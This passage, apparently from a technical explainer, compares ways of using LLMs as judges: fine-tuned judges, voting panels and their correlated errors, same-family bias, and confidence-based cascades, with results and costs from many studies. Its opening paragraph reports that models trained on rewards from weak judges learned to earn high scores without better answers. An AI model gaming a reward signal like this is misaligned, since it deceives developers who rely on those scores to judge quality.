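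Fine-tuning and reasoning can work together. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes Qwen 3 8B judges trained on a stronger judge's reasoning. Judges trained on longer reasoning performed better. When these judges supplied the reward for training other models, those with the least reasoning were the easiest to exploit, and the models trained on their rewards learned to earn high scores without giving better answers.

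A fine-tuned judge also goes out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer ones. On olympiad-style maths, judges built from three base models with three training methods all became less accurate. Training on the newer answers instead improved accuracy by up to 7.6 points, and the retrained judges were nearly as good or better on the old answers. Almost all the judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data.

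A company that replaces the model behind its product every few months would therefore need to keep collecting labelled answers and retraining its judge. With a prompted judge, it would instead rerun a labelled test set and perhaps rewrite a sentence of the prompt.

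## The case for panels that vote without discussion

A panel puts the same question to several models and counts their votes. Asking one judge repeatedly can't correct an error it makes every time, but a different model may not make that error. No call depends on another judge's verdict, so all the calls can run at once. A panel of small, cheap models can also cost less than one large judge.

### Three small judges against GPT-4

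Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for panels that vote without discussion in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, when GPT-4 was the usual judge. The researchers, who work at Cohere, built a panel from their company's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For questions with a known answer, each model marked a reply correct or incorrect, and the majority decided. For open-ended requests from Chatbot Arena, each model scored the reply from one to five, and the panel's score was the average.

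These are the kappas with human labels on three sets of factual questions:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three question-answering datasets, but Haiku alone achieved most of that advantage. Compared with its best member, the panel scored 0.014 higher on Natural Questions, 0.004 higher on TriviaQA, and 0.006 lower on HotpotQA. The panel's advantage was larger on the open-ended requests, where its scores for different models had a correlation of 0.917 with the Arena's public ranking, compared with 0.883 for the best single members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

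GPT-4 also had a poor prompt for the factual questions. The judges only had to check whether a reply contained the reference answer, but Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used too much outside knowledge. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, close to that of the small models.

At early 2024 prices, the three small models together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, so the panel was seven to eight times cheaper. With the token counts from the earlier cost example, three judges priced like Claude Haiku 4.5 would now cost 1.65 cents per verdict, less than Claude Opus 5.5 (2.2 cents) but more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1.1 cents). A panel of small models therefore saves money only if it replaces one of the most expensive judges.

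### The jury theorem

The theoretical argument for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the jury grows.

For nine judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least five of them are. Adding the probabilities of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes gives

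0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040 ≈ 0.90

A majority vote of nine judges, each right 70% of the time, could match one judge that is right 90% of the time if the nine make their mistakes independently. If they all made their mistakes on the same items, the panel would be right only 70% of the time.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a panel will beat its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, and all three err independently, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker judges too often outvote the better one when it is right.

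### How many votes a panel is worth

A researcher can test whether two judges err independently by recording which items each gets wrong and calculating the correlation, φ, between those records. φ is 1 when the judges fail on exactly the same items and 0 when their errors are unrelated. Two judges that are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% if they erred independently. With a φ of 0.391, they would both be wrong on about 17%.

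Correlation limits how much averaging can reduce random variation. The average of *k* votes with an average correlation of φ has (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times the variance of one vote. With *n* independent votes, the variance falls to 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

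Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. On the main dataset, φ averaged 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes

Five judges with the same correlation would provide as much information as 1.95 independent judges. As the panel grows, that number approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even a hundred such judges would provide less information than three independent ones.

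In two of Kohli's datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. Each item in these three datasets has labels from 100 people, and the most common label counts as correct. Kohli also used RewardBench, where the judge chooses the better of two replies. Kohli used 1,000 items from each source.

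| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The best single judge roughly equalled the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. Kohli chose that judge using the same items, which slightly inflates its score, but its 6.5-point lead on SNLI is too large to be luck. On MNLI, removing any one of six of the panel's nine members also made the panel more accurate.

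Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If they had erred independently, the error rate would have been about 0.02%.

Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a φ of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

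Changing how the votes were combined helped very little. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes. At best, these two methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes. A third method, which favoured judges with less correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

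However, the predicted 94% on MNLI is probably out of reach for any panel. Kohli's simulation allowed for shared difficulty by sorting items into three bands, but differences within a band still count as a failure of independence. Some labels are also debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and on 22 of these, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the "correct" label.

Human votes are a fairer standard. Even people who never confer tend to disagree with the majority on the same ambiguous items, so their errors are correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels drawn at random are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models' votes are worth.

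Repeated votes from one model are worth still less. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen 3 models, and of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At those levels, nine Qwen 3 votes are worth about 1.0 independent votes, and nine MiniMax votes about 1.4. The tasks differ, so the comparison with Kohli's panel is rough, but it suggests that a team paying for nine votes should take them from different models.

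### More judges, or better-chosen ones

Newer models and a much larger panel don't change the result. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave Kohli's three language-inference tasks to 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By Kohli's measure, the panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three tasks. A different panel of 32 judged whether online comments were toxic and was worth 1.68.

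The number is higher if the aim is to predict how people will divide. If 60 of 100 people choose one label and 40 choose another, a panel that splits 19 to 13 predicts the division much better than a unanimous one, even though both may have the right majority. By this measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people drawn at random. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would do no better than 4.0 people.

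Choosing a panel's members carefully helps more than adding members. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five and of seven on four datasets, and compared them with a panel of the most accurate individual models. In all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, some other panel was both more accurate and more varied in its errors. Replacing one or two of the most accurate models was enough to raise the panel's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

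The replacements were often mediocre judges, ranking between 11th and 32nd of the 32 when judging alone, while the models they replaced ranked in the top seven. A weaker judge can help if it is right on some of the items that the strong judges all get wrong.

These gains may be smaller in practice, because Li and colleagues used the same items to choose the panels and to score them. For each case they compared thousands of possible swaps, and some would look good by luck. A team would also need labelled items to find the right swap, and it could use the same labels to find the best single judge.

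### When nobody knows which judge is best

Comparing a panel with the best single judge is a demanding test, because a team needs labels to identify that judge. A team without labels has to pick by reputation or price, so the more realistic comparison is with something closer to an average member, and panels usually beat the average. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would score on average.

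Price is a poor guide to which judge will agree with people. Han and Kim counted how often each of their five judges reached a clear conclusion that matched the human votes on 23 pairs of systems:

| Judge | Clear and matching conclusions, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 |
| Majority of all five | 20 |

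The majority vote did worse than the two best judges, but better than the other three and the average of 16.6. A team that chose Opus because it was the largest model would have done better with the vote.

Han and Kim also tested the common precaution of accepting a conclusion only if a judge from a second provider reaches it too. GPT-6 Luna alone reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, and no conclusion on the other 15 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and shared one error, so requiring both added nothing. When two judges agree, a team without labels can't tell whether the second has filtered out the first one's errors or repeated them.

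Sometimes a panel beats all its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used a panel to check whether product descriptions supported details such as colour or weight. They combined seven models with three prompts each to make 21 judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Even so, its majority vote matched the final labels on 95.0% of 12,726 products, and no single judge did better.

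The labels favoured the panel somewhat. Each product started with a label from the program that generated the data, and an expert reviewed that label only if the panel disagreed with it. Otherwise the label was kept, and any single judge that disagreed with it was marked wrong. An expert later checked 400 of these accepted labels and overturned 3%, so the panel's lead is probably real but a little smaller than it looks.

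Using several models helped more than using several prompts. Three models with one prompt each scored 91.8%, while one model with three prompts scored 89.9%. The full panel cost $22.83 per thousand products, or about 2.3 cents per product for 21 calls.

Results on other tasks are less favourable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compares judges with human preferences about advertising in chatbot replies. The majority vote of eight judges scored 47.9% in one test and 50.4% in another, while the best single judges scored 48.1% and 50.3%. So a panel seems to be a reasonable way to get close to the best judge's score without knowing which judge is best, but it doesn't seem to beat that score reliably.

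A small panel is enough to reduce bias. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), average bias on sentiment and toxicity tasks fell steadily as panels grew from one judge to five, and the largest drop came from adding the second judge.

### Judges that favour their own family

A panel also makes a comparison of models less dependent on the biases of one model family. Verga and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy scores for several models with human scores. On HotpotQA, the panel's differences from the human scores varied less across models than any other judge's, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

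In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four families of open models to separate judges' favouritism towards their own family from real differences in quality. Judges from each family compared answers from all four, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. A judge could assess answers from other models in its family, but not its own.

The natural test is to ask whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to the others. By that test, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased, with a 16-point preference, and the Yi judge looked neutral. But Qwen's answers were the best overall and Yi's the worst. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and compared the judges. The table counts a tie as half a win:

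| Answers from | Wins given by same-family judge | Average from the other three | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The judge from each of the four model families favored its own family's answers, by 6.7 points on average. The preference remained after Awuni and colleagues controlled for answer length and human judgments of quality. Familiarity may be one cause, since the tokens in same-family answers were about twice as predictable to the judges as those in other answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability caused it.

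If a program averages the verdicts of three judges and only one shares a family with a candidate, that judge's 6.7-point preference for its own family shrinks to about 2.2 points. The panel's make-up still matters. On 18.5% of comparisons, a panel with one judge related to one of the candidates gave a different result from a panel that weighted all four families equally.

These are older open models with severe position bias, and they reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers swapped positions. Current commercial judges may not share their family preference, but it is still safer to use judges from several families and to avoid filling the panel with models from one candidate's family.

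### Agreement on reasoning problems

The best results for cross-model voting come from tasks where the models solve a problem themselves. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen 3 235B attempt each problem twelve times and compared ways of picking the final answer. One was to take Qwen's most common answer. Another was to have several different models each solve the problem once, without seeing Qwen's attempts, and take the answer most of them reached.

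On 30 problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, Qwen's most common answer was right on 11. The panel chose the right answer on 17, which were all the problems Qwen solved in at least one attempt. On 674 olympiad problems, the panel raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6%. On graduate-level science questions, it raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

More attempts by one model didn't close the gap. In a related test on the AIME problems, four models with one attempt each got 70.0% right, while 32 attempts by Qwen got 43.3%. Some of that difference could come from stronger models in the panel, but when Liu compared models of similar accuracy, different models still beat repeated attempts by 12.5 to 16.7 points.

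The models' errors were strongly correlated, at 0.68 between attempts by one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. At a correlation of 0.47, four models' votes are worth only about 1.7 independent votes.

Voting still worked because the models often failed on the same problem with different wrong answers. If two of four models solve a maths problem and the other two make different mistakes, the right answer gets two votes and each wrong answer gets one. If four judges are choosing between two answers and two of them are mistaken, those two must pick the same wrong answer, and the vote is tied. The whole panel agreed on one wrong answer on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, but never did so on AIME.

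A pairwise verdict has only two options, or three with ties, so judges can't expect the full benefit that Liu found. For mathematics, a team might do better by asking several models to solve the problem and then checking the answer being judged against their most common solution. Liu found that such a vote doesn't beat the strongest model when the models' abilities differ widely, but a team rarely knows beforehand which model is strongest.

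Factual claims are a harder case, because several models can lack the same fact. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) altered a number or a name in each of a set of true statements, then asked three small models whether the results were true. They counted only false claims that GPT-4o could detect. The three models unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers, about three times as many as independent errors would produce. For altered names, the rate was only 3.1%, but that was 18 times the rate expected from independent errors.

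Larger judges had the same weakness. Of 190 false scientific claims, the three small models unanimously accepted 10, and a panel of much larger models accepted 21.

Reference texts helped much more than larger models did. When Zhou and Lin gave the small judges the published abstract that contradicted each scientific claim, the panel no longer accepted any of the claims unanimously. Finding evidence with a simple keyword search worked less well. Rechecking accepted claims against the single sentence the search found cut the share of false claims that the majority accepted from 21.1% to 1.6%, but it also cut the share of true claims accepted from 59.5% to 29.5%.

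## The case for extra calls only on doubtful items

Debates, panels and repeated sampling usually use the same number of calls on every item, although most items don't need the extra calls. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as judges on 4,850 items from three benchmarks. The models included JEV, a very cheap judge, and GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per verdict.

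The other 13 judges were all right on 3,286 items (68%). On those items, JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 99.7%. Both scored 9.6% on the 311 items that at least ten of the 13 got wrong, though many of the labels on those items are questionable. GPT-6's advantage came from the remaining quarter of the items. A team that could recognise those items in advance would need to pay for a second opinion only on them.

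### How a cascade works and what it costs

A cascade uses the first judge's confidence to find the doubtful items. A cheap judge gives each item a verdict and a confidence score, and a program keeps the verdict if the score meets a threshold. Otherwise, the program escalates the item to a more expensive judge, whose verdict replaces the first one. Some cascades add a third judge, or let the last judge abstain and leave the item for a person.

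If the cheap judge's verdict costs c, the costly judge's costs C, and the program escalates a share s of the items, the average cost per item is

c + sC

This is less than the cost of sending everything to the costly judge as long as s is below 1 − c/C. In the earlier cost example, a verdict costs 0.55 cents from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.2 cents from Claude Opus 5.5, so a cascade from Haiku to Opus saves money if it escalates fewer than 75% of items. If it escalates 30%, the average cost is

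0.55 + 0.30 × 2.2 = 1.21 cents

which is 45% less than using Opus for everything. Waiting time follows the same formula, but the average hides a wide spread, because an escalated item has to wait for both judges.

On escalated items, the cascade's verdict is the costly judge's verdict. Any difference in accuracy between the cascade and the costly judge therefore comes from the items the cheap judge keeps:

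difference in accuracy = (1 − s) × (cheap judge's accuracy − costly judge's accuracy, on the kept items)

The cheap judge can be much less accurate overall without making the final verdicts worse, provided that it makes its extra mistakes on items it escalates.

The second stage can also be a debate. *CascadeDebate* (2026) uses debate only for the uncertain cases. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a single judge's verdict costs 1.1 cents and a debate among three agents costs 8.1 cents. Debating a quarter of the items would bring the average to about 3.1 cents per item. Li and colleagues point out that a second judge who reads the first verdict, as happens in a debate, has more information, but its errors then depend on the first judge's.

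### Setting the threshold from labelled data

An LLM judge can be overconfident, so its stated confidence is not a reliable threshold for accepting its verdicts. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested such a threshold with GPT-4 Turbo on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The target was 85% agreement with people, and every verdict with a confidence of at least 85% was accepted. Because the judge was overconfident, the accepted verdicts met the target in only 0.1% of 1,000 trials.

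Their own method sets the threshold using 500 human-labelled items. It starts with a very strict threshold, counts how many verdicts the judge would keep and how many of those disagree with the label, and calculates a plausible upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step, stopping before that limit exceeds the rate the user will tolerate.

Suppose the user wants 90% agreement, which allows an error rate of up to 10%, and accepts a 10% risk of missing that target. At one threshold, the judge keeps 200 verdicts and 12 are wrong, an observed error rate of 6%. The upper limit from the binomial distribution is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At a looser threshold, the judge keeps 300 verdicts and 25 are wrong. The observed rate is 8.3% and the upper limit is about 10.8%, which exceeds the allowed 10%, so the method uses the stricter threshold. Even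 with no errors, the judge would have to keep at least 22 labelled items for a threshold to pass.

In a cascade, the method repeats this for each judge, using only the labelled items that earlier judges passed on. With three judges, each gets a third of the permitted 10% risk, so the whole cascade stays within 10%.

Jung and colleagues built a cascade from Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo and compared it with simpler rules. These are the results on Chatbot Arena with a target of 85%:

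| Method | Items that got a verdict | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, loosest threshold that met the target on the labelled items | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with tested thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third method fails nearly half the time because it does not account for chance variation in the labelled sample. The cascade met its target about as often as the theory guarantees, and GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts.

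The guarantee covers only the items that get a verdict. Here the cascade abstained on 36.8% of all items, so a team that needs a verdict on every item has to find another way to judge those. The abstained items are also harder for people to judge. In a separate sample with several annotators per item, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on items the cascade judged, compared with 82% on items where it abstained.

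The guarantee is also an average, so a cascade can meet an 85% target overall while doing much worse on one kind of request. It depends, too, on future items resembling the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of mismatch by setting the thresholds on answers from one group of models and judging answers from another. The cascade still met the 85% target in 91% of trials, although it gave verdicts on only 55.4% of items. But changing which models write the answers is a fairly mild change. A new product or kind of user could change the requests as well, and a team would need fresh labels to know whether the threshold still held.

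A strict target can use up the savings. With an 80% target and one call per judge, the cascade cost 21.5% as much as using GPT-4 for everything and gave verdicts on 77.6% of items. With an 85% target, it cost 65.5% as much and gave verdicts on 60.9%. At that target, each verdict cost about 8% more than one from GPT-4, because the items it abstained on had gone through all three judges.

### A first judge that writes no text

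JEV, made by TypeSafe, takes the idea of a cheap first judge much further. It reads the question, the answers and a list of permitted verdicts, and returns a probability for each verdict without generating any text. At the time of the tests, it cost $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and its median response time was 0.15 seconds.

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used JEV's highest probability as its confidence. JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders. A program then averaged the two results and sent the pair to GPT-6 if the confidence was below a threshold. For the first two rows below, they chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs before looking at the test results. For the last two, they ran the cascade live on new sets of items and chose a threshold for each set using 100 labelled pairs.

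| Test set | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Pairs escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench, answers by GPT-4o | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| PPE (knowledge, maths, code, instructions) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench, answers by Claude | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |

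The cascade was about as accurate as GPT-6 on all four sets, but it saved much less where JEV was weak. JEV does well when the verdict is evident from the text, as with tone, refusals or a claim checked against supplied evidence. On tasks where it had to work something out, it trailed GPT-6 by 13 points on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles.

Across the first two sets, the cascade scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6, at 41% of the cost. It escalated 31.5% of the pairs, and JEV's own fee was negligible. The cost share was higher than the escalation rate because JudgeBench pairs cost nearly three times as much to judge with GPT-6 as RewardBench pairs, and the cascade escalated far more of the JudgeBench pairs. C in the formula therefore has to be the average cost of the escalated items, which may well be higher than the average for all items. Using the average for all items here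 would give a predicted cost of about 32%.

GPT-6 is also a weak baseline, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate on the full 4,850 items (91.1% against 90.0%) at half the price. A cascade from JEV to Sol scored 91.2%, hardly more accurate than Sol alone, but at about a third of the cost. That result used a threshold of 0.9, which Li and colleagues applied after the fact. With the threshold they had chosen for Sol in advance, 0.7, the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, too few to show that 0.7 was too loose for it.

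They therefore recommend a stricter rule. For each labelled item, the team scores the cascade +1 if it is right and the costly judge is wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. With a mean score of d and a standard deviation of *sd* over *n* items, it accepts a threshold only if

d − 1.645 × sd/√n ≥ −0.02

For example, a cascade that loses two items out of 100 and gains none has d = −0.02 and a lower limit of about −0.043, so it fails. In simulations with 96 labels, using this rule led to a threshold that lost more than two points about 5% of the time. Using only the average did so 40% to 50% of the time.

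OpenAI, which makes both GPT-6 and Sol, provided API credits for the research.

### Does a judge know when it is wrong?

Every cascade depends on the first judge being less confident when it is wrong. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling correct verdicts from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

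| Judge | Source of confidence | Items | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Asked to state it | AlpacaEval (chat replies) | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Probability of its verdict | AlpacaEval | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Simulated annotators | AlpacaEval | 0.72 |
| JEV | Probability of its verdict | RewardBench | 0.88 |
| JEV | Probability of its verdict | JudgeBench | 0.73 |
| JEV | Probability of its verdict | RM-Bench, wrong answer more elaborate | 0.76 |
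| JEV | Probability of its verdict | General replies with no reference text | 0.50 |

The first three rows come from Jung and colleagues and the rest from Li and colleagues. Jung and colleagues simulated annotators by giving the judge examples of one person's past choices, repeating this for five people, and averaging the probabilities. On AlpacaEval, most of the improvement remained when they replaced the people's choices with random ones (0.71), so the benefit there may have come mainly from varying the prompt. Using five simulated annotators instead of one cost more than four times as much and raised the share of Chatbot Arena items that got a verdict by only 2.3 percentage points.

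Newer models' stated confidence seems to be a better guide to whether their judgments are right. GPT-6's stated probabilities had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91 on the three main benchmarks in Li and colleagues' test. These probabilities don't help much in a cascade where GPT-6 comes last, unless a person can take over the items on which its confidence is low.

The clearest failure is in the last row of the table, where JEV had to classify whether general replies contained false claims, with no reference text to check them against. It was right 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. GPT-5.4 did little better, at 56.0%, and was even more confident. No confidence threshold can help pick out which of these replies need extra calls.

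A judge whose confidence is useful can still pair poorly with the judge it escalates to. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with JEV and Decider, a similar model from Perplexity. They compared both with three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine sets of human-labeled items. Each of the 5,003 items required judging whether, or how well, a text met one criterion.

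Three language models judged JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scores. Of their 252 verdicts on these 84 items, 242 (96%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about half of the verdicts would have done so. For Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated the wrong answer.

Some of these errors may be defensible, because when several people had rated the same item, they had usually disagreed. The judges tended to score more harshly than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, adding those conventions to the criteria might correct errors that a second judge would repeat.

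Cascades saved money but added little accuracy, because the judges shared so many errors. Rao and Callison-Burch chose thresholds on one half of each set and tested them on the other. Cascades starting with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 points, and did worse than that judge on six of the nine sets. Choosing thresholds with hindsight raised the largest gain to 2.0 points, and to 2.7 across variations in prompting and reasoning effort. But on seven of the nine sets, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half its cost. Rao and Callison-Burch, of the University of Pennsylvania, report no incentives from TypeSafe, Perplexity or their competitors.

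These findings conflict less with the gains over GPT-6 than they seem to. Rao and Callison-Burch compared cascades with the best judge for each set, which is harder to beat than one chosen model. The other study also shows a pattern of shared errors. JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1 on 2,332 items, and JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of them. About 50 of those verdicts did not match the benchmark's labels. Accepting them makes the cascade no worse than GPT-6, but escalating them would not have corrected them.

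### Choosing judges by type of item

A team can also decide which items need more judges by item type. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, start with a labelled sample that every available judge has already judged. A program first picks the judge whose verdicts best predict the labels. It then adds judges one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the prediction, and stops when no remaining judge would reduce the squared error by more than 0.005. It repeats this search within each type of item, so it may call a judge only for the type where that judge helps.

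This avoids paying for judges that repeat one another. When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge to the pool, the program ignored them.

On LLMBar, they used seven judges, mostly small open models. The results are averages over ten random divisions of the data:

| Method | Calls per item | Squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 1 | 0.218 | 68.2% |
| Confidence cascade | 2.52 | 0.211 | not given |
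| Judges chosen by type of item | 3.46 | 0.188 | 73.3% |
| All seven, simple combination | 7 | 0.212 | 66.9% |
| All seven, trained combination | 7 | 0.180 | not given |

The simple combination of seven judges probably did worse than one judge because it had too few labelled items to learn from. It looks up the exact pattern of seven verdicts and predicts the average label for that pattern in the labelled sample, rather than taking a majority vote. Seven judges choosing between two answers can produce 128 patterns, and there were only about 420 labelled items, so many of the averages must have rested on a handful of items. The trained combination had lower error than any other method in the table, so the seven verdicts did contain useful information.

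The program also chose judges using LLMBar's categories, which separate natural items from several kinds of deliberately misleading ones. A live system might not have this help, since real requests don't come with labels marking an answer as misleading.

The choice of judges was unstable too. With half as many labelled items, the program's accuracy stayed about the same (73.7%), but its plan shared only about a quarter of its calls with the original plan. A stricter stopping rule did better with fewer calls, reaching 74.4% accuracy with an average of two per item. A team could reasonably trust the finding that two or three judges are enough for such items, but not the program's choice of which judges to use.

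On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the program stopped after one judge, which scored 62.6%, while the simple combination of all seven scored 61.9%. Extra calls can't raise the score much when each label is a single user's vote.

### Spending repeat calls where scores vary

Doubt can also determine how many times to ask the same judge. If a judge gives one answer an 8 every time and another anything from 3 to 9, repeated sampling is wasted on the first and useful for the second. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, divide a fixed number of calls on this basis. Each new call goes to the item with the largest value of

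σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of the judge's scores for that item and *n* is the number of calls it has already had. Over time, each item gets calls in proportion to its variance.

Suppose the scores for two items have variances of 4 and 1, and we can make ten calls in total. With five calls each, the average scores have variances of 0.8 and 0.2. With eight calls for the first item and two for the second, both averages have a variance of 0.5, so the less certain estimate improves.

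The saving is largest when a few items account for most of the variation. For example, ten of 100 replies might have a variance of 1 and the other ninety a variance of 0.1. Bringing every average down to a variance of 0.1 would take 1,000 calls if every reply got the same number, but only 190 if the ten variable replies got ten calls each and the others got one. In practice the variances are unknown, and estimating each one takes at least two calls, so the total would be at least 280.

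Saha and colleagues report that their method reaches the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many calls.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices. The best judge for each item has the lowest product of price and variance. A judge that costs 1 unit and has a variance of 2 has a product of 2, while a judge that costs 5 units and has a variance of 0.5 has a product of 2.5, so asking the cheaper judge several times is better.

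Both methods assume that a judge's scores are right on average and that only random error needs removing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealisation that may hold approximately after calibration. Without calibration, it could badly mislead a team. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would have no variance, so the method would treat it as the best judge available, regardless of price. Qwen 3 8B, the consistent but heavily biased judge in Norman and colleagues' tests, is a less extreme example. These methods are therefore a good way to reduce repeated sampling only once a team has other reasons to trust its judge.

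### When a cascade pays

A cascade needs a first judge that is cheap, confident enough to keep most items, and usually right when it is confident. Li and colleagues tried other first judges in front of GPT-6, using the same rule for setting the threshold. GPT-4.1 mini kept only 8.1% of JudgeBench pairs, so that cascade cost 98% as much as GPT-6 alone. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, kept 63.3% of the pairs, but its cascade was 7.4 points less accurate than GPT-6 alone.

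Measuring confidence can also add to the cost. JEV returns its confidence with the verdict at no extra charge. A judge that has to answer several times to show how much its scores vary is no longer a cheap first step, which is probably one reason escalation failed in Lail and Markham's tests.

A cascade works best on a large volume of mostly routine items, such as checking replies against supplied documents. It can then cut the cost of a strong judge by more than half with little or no loss of accuracy, and most verdicts arrive sooner. In a live run on a mixture of easy and hard pairs, the median wait fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.27, but the slowest 5% of verdicts still took more than four seconds. The gain in speed is therefore smaller for a product that must answer within a fixed time.

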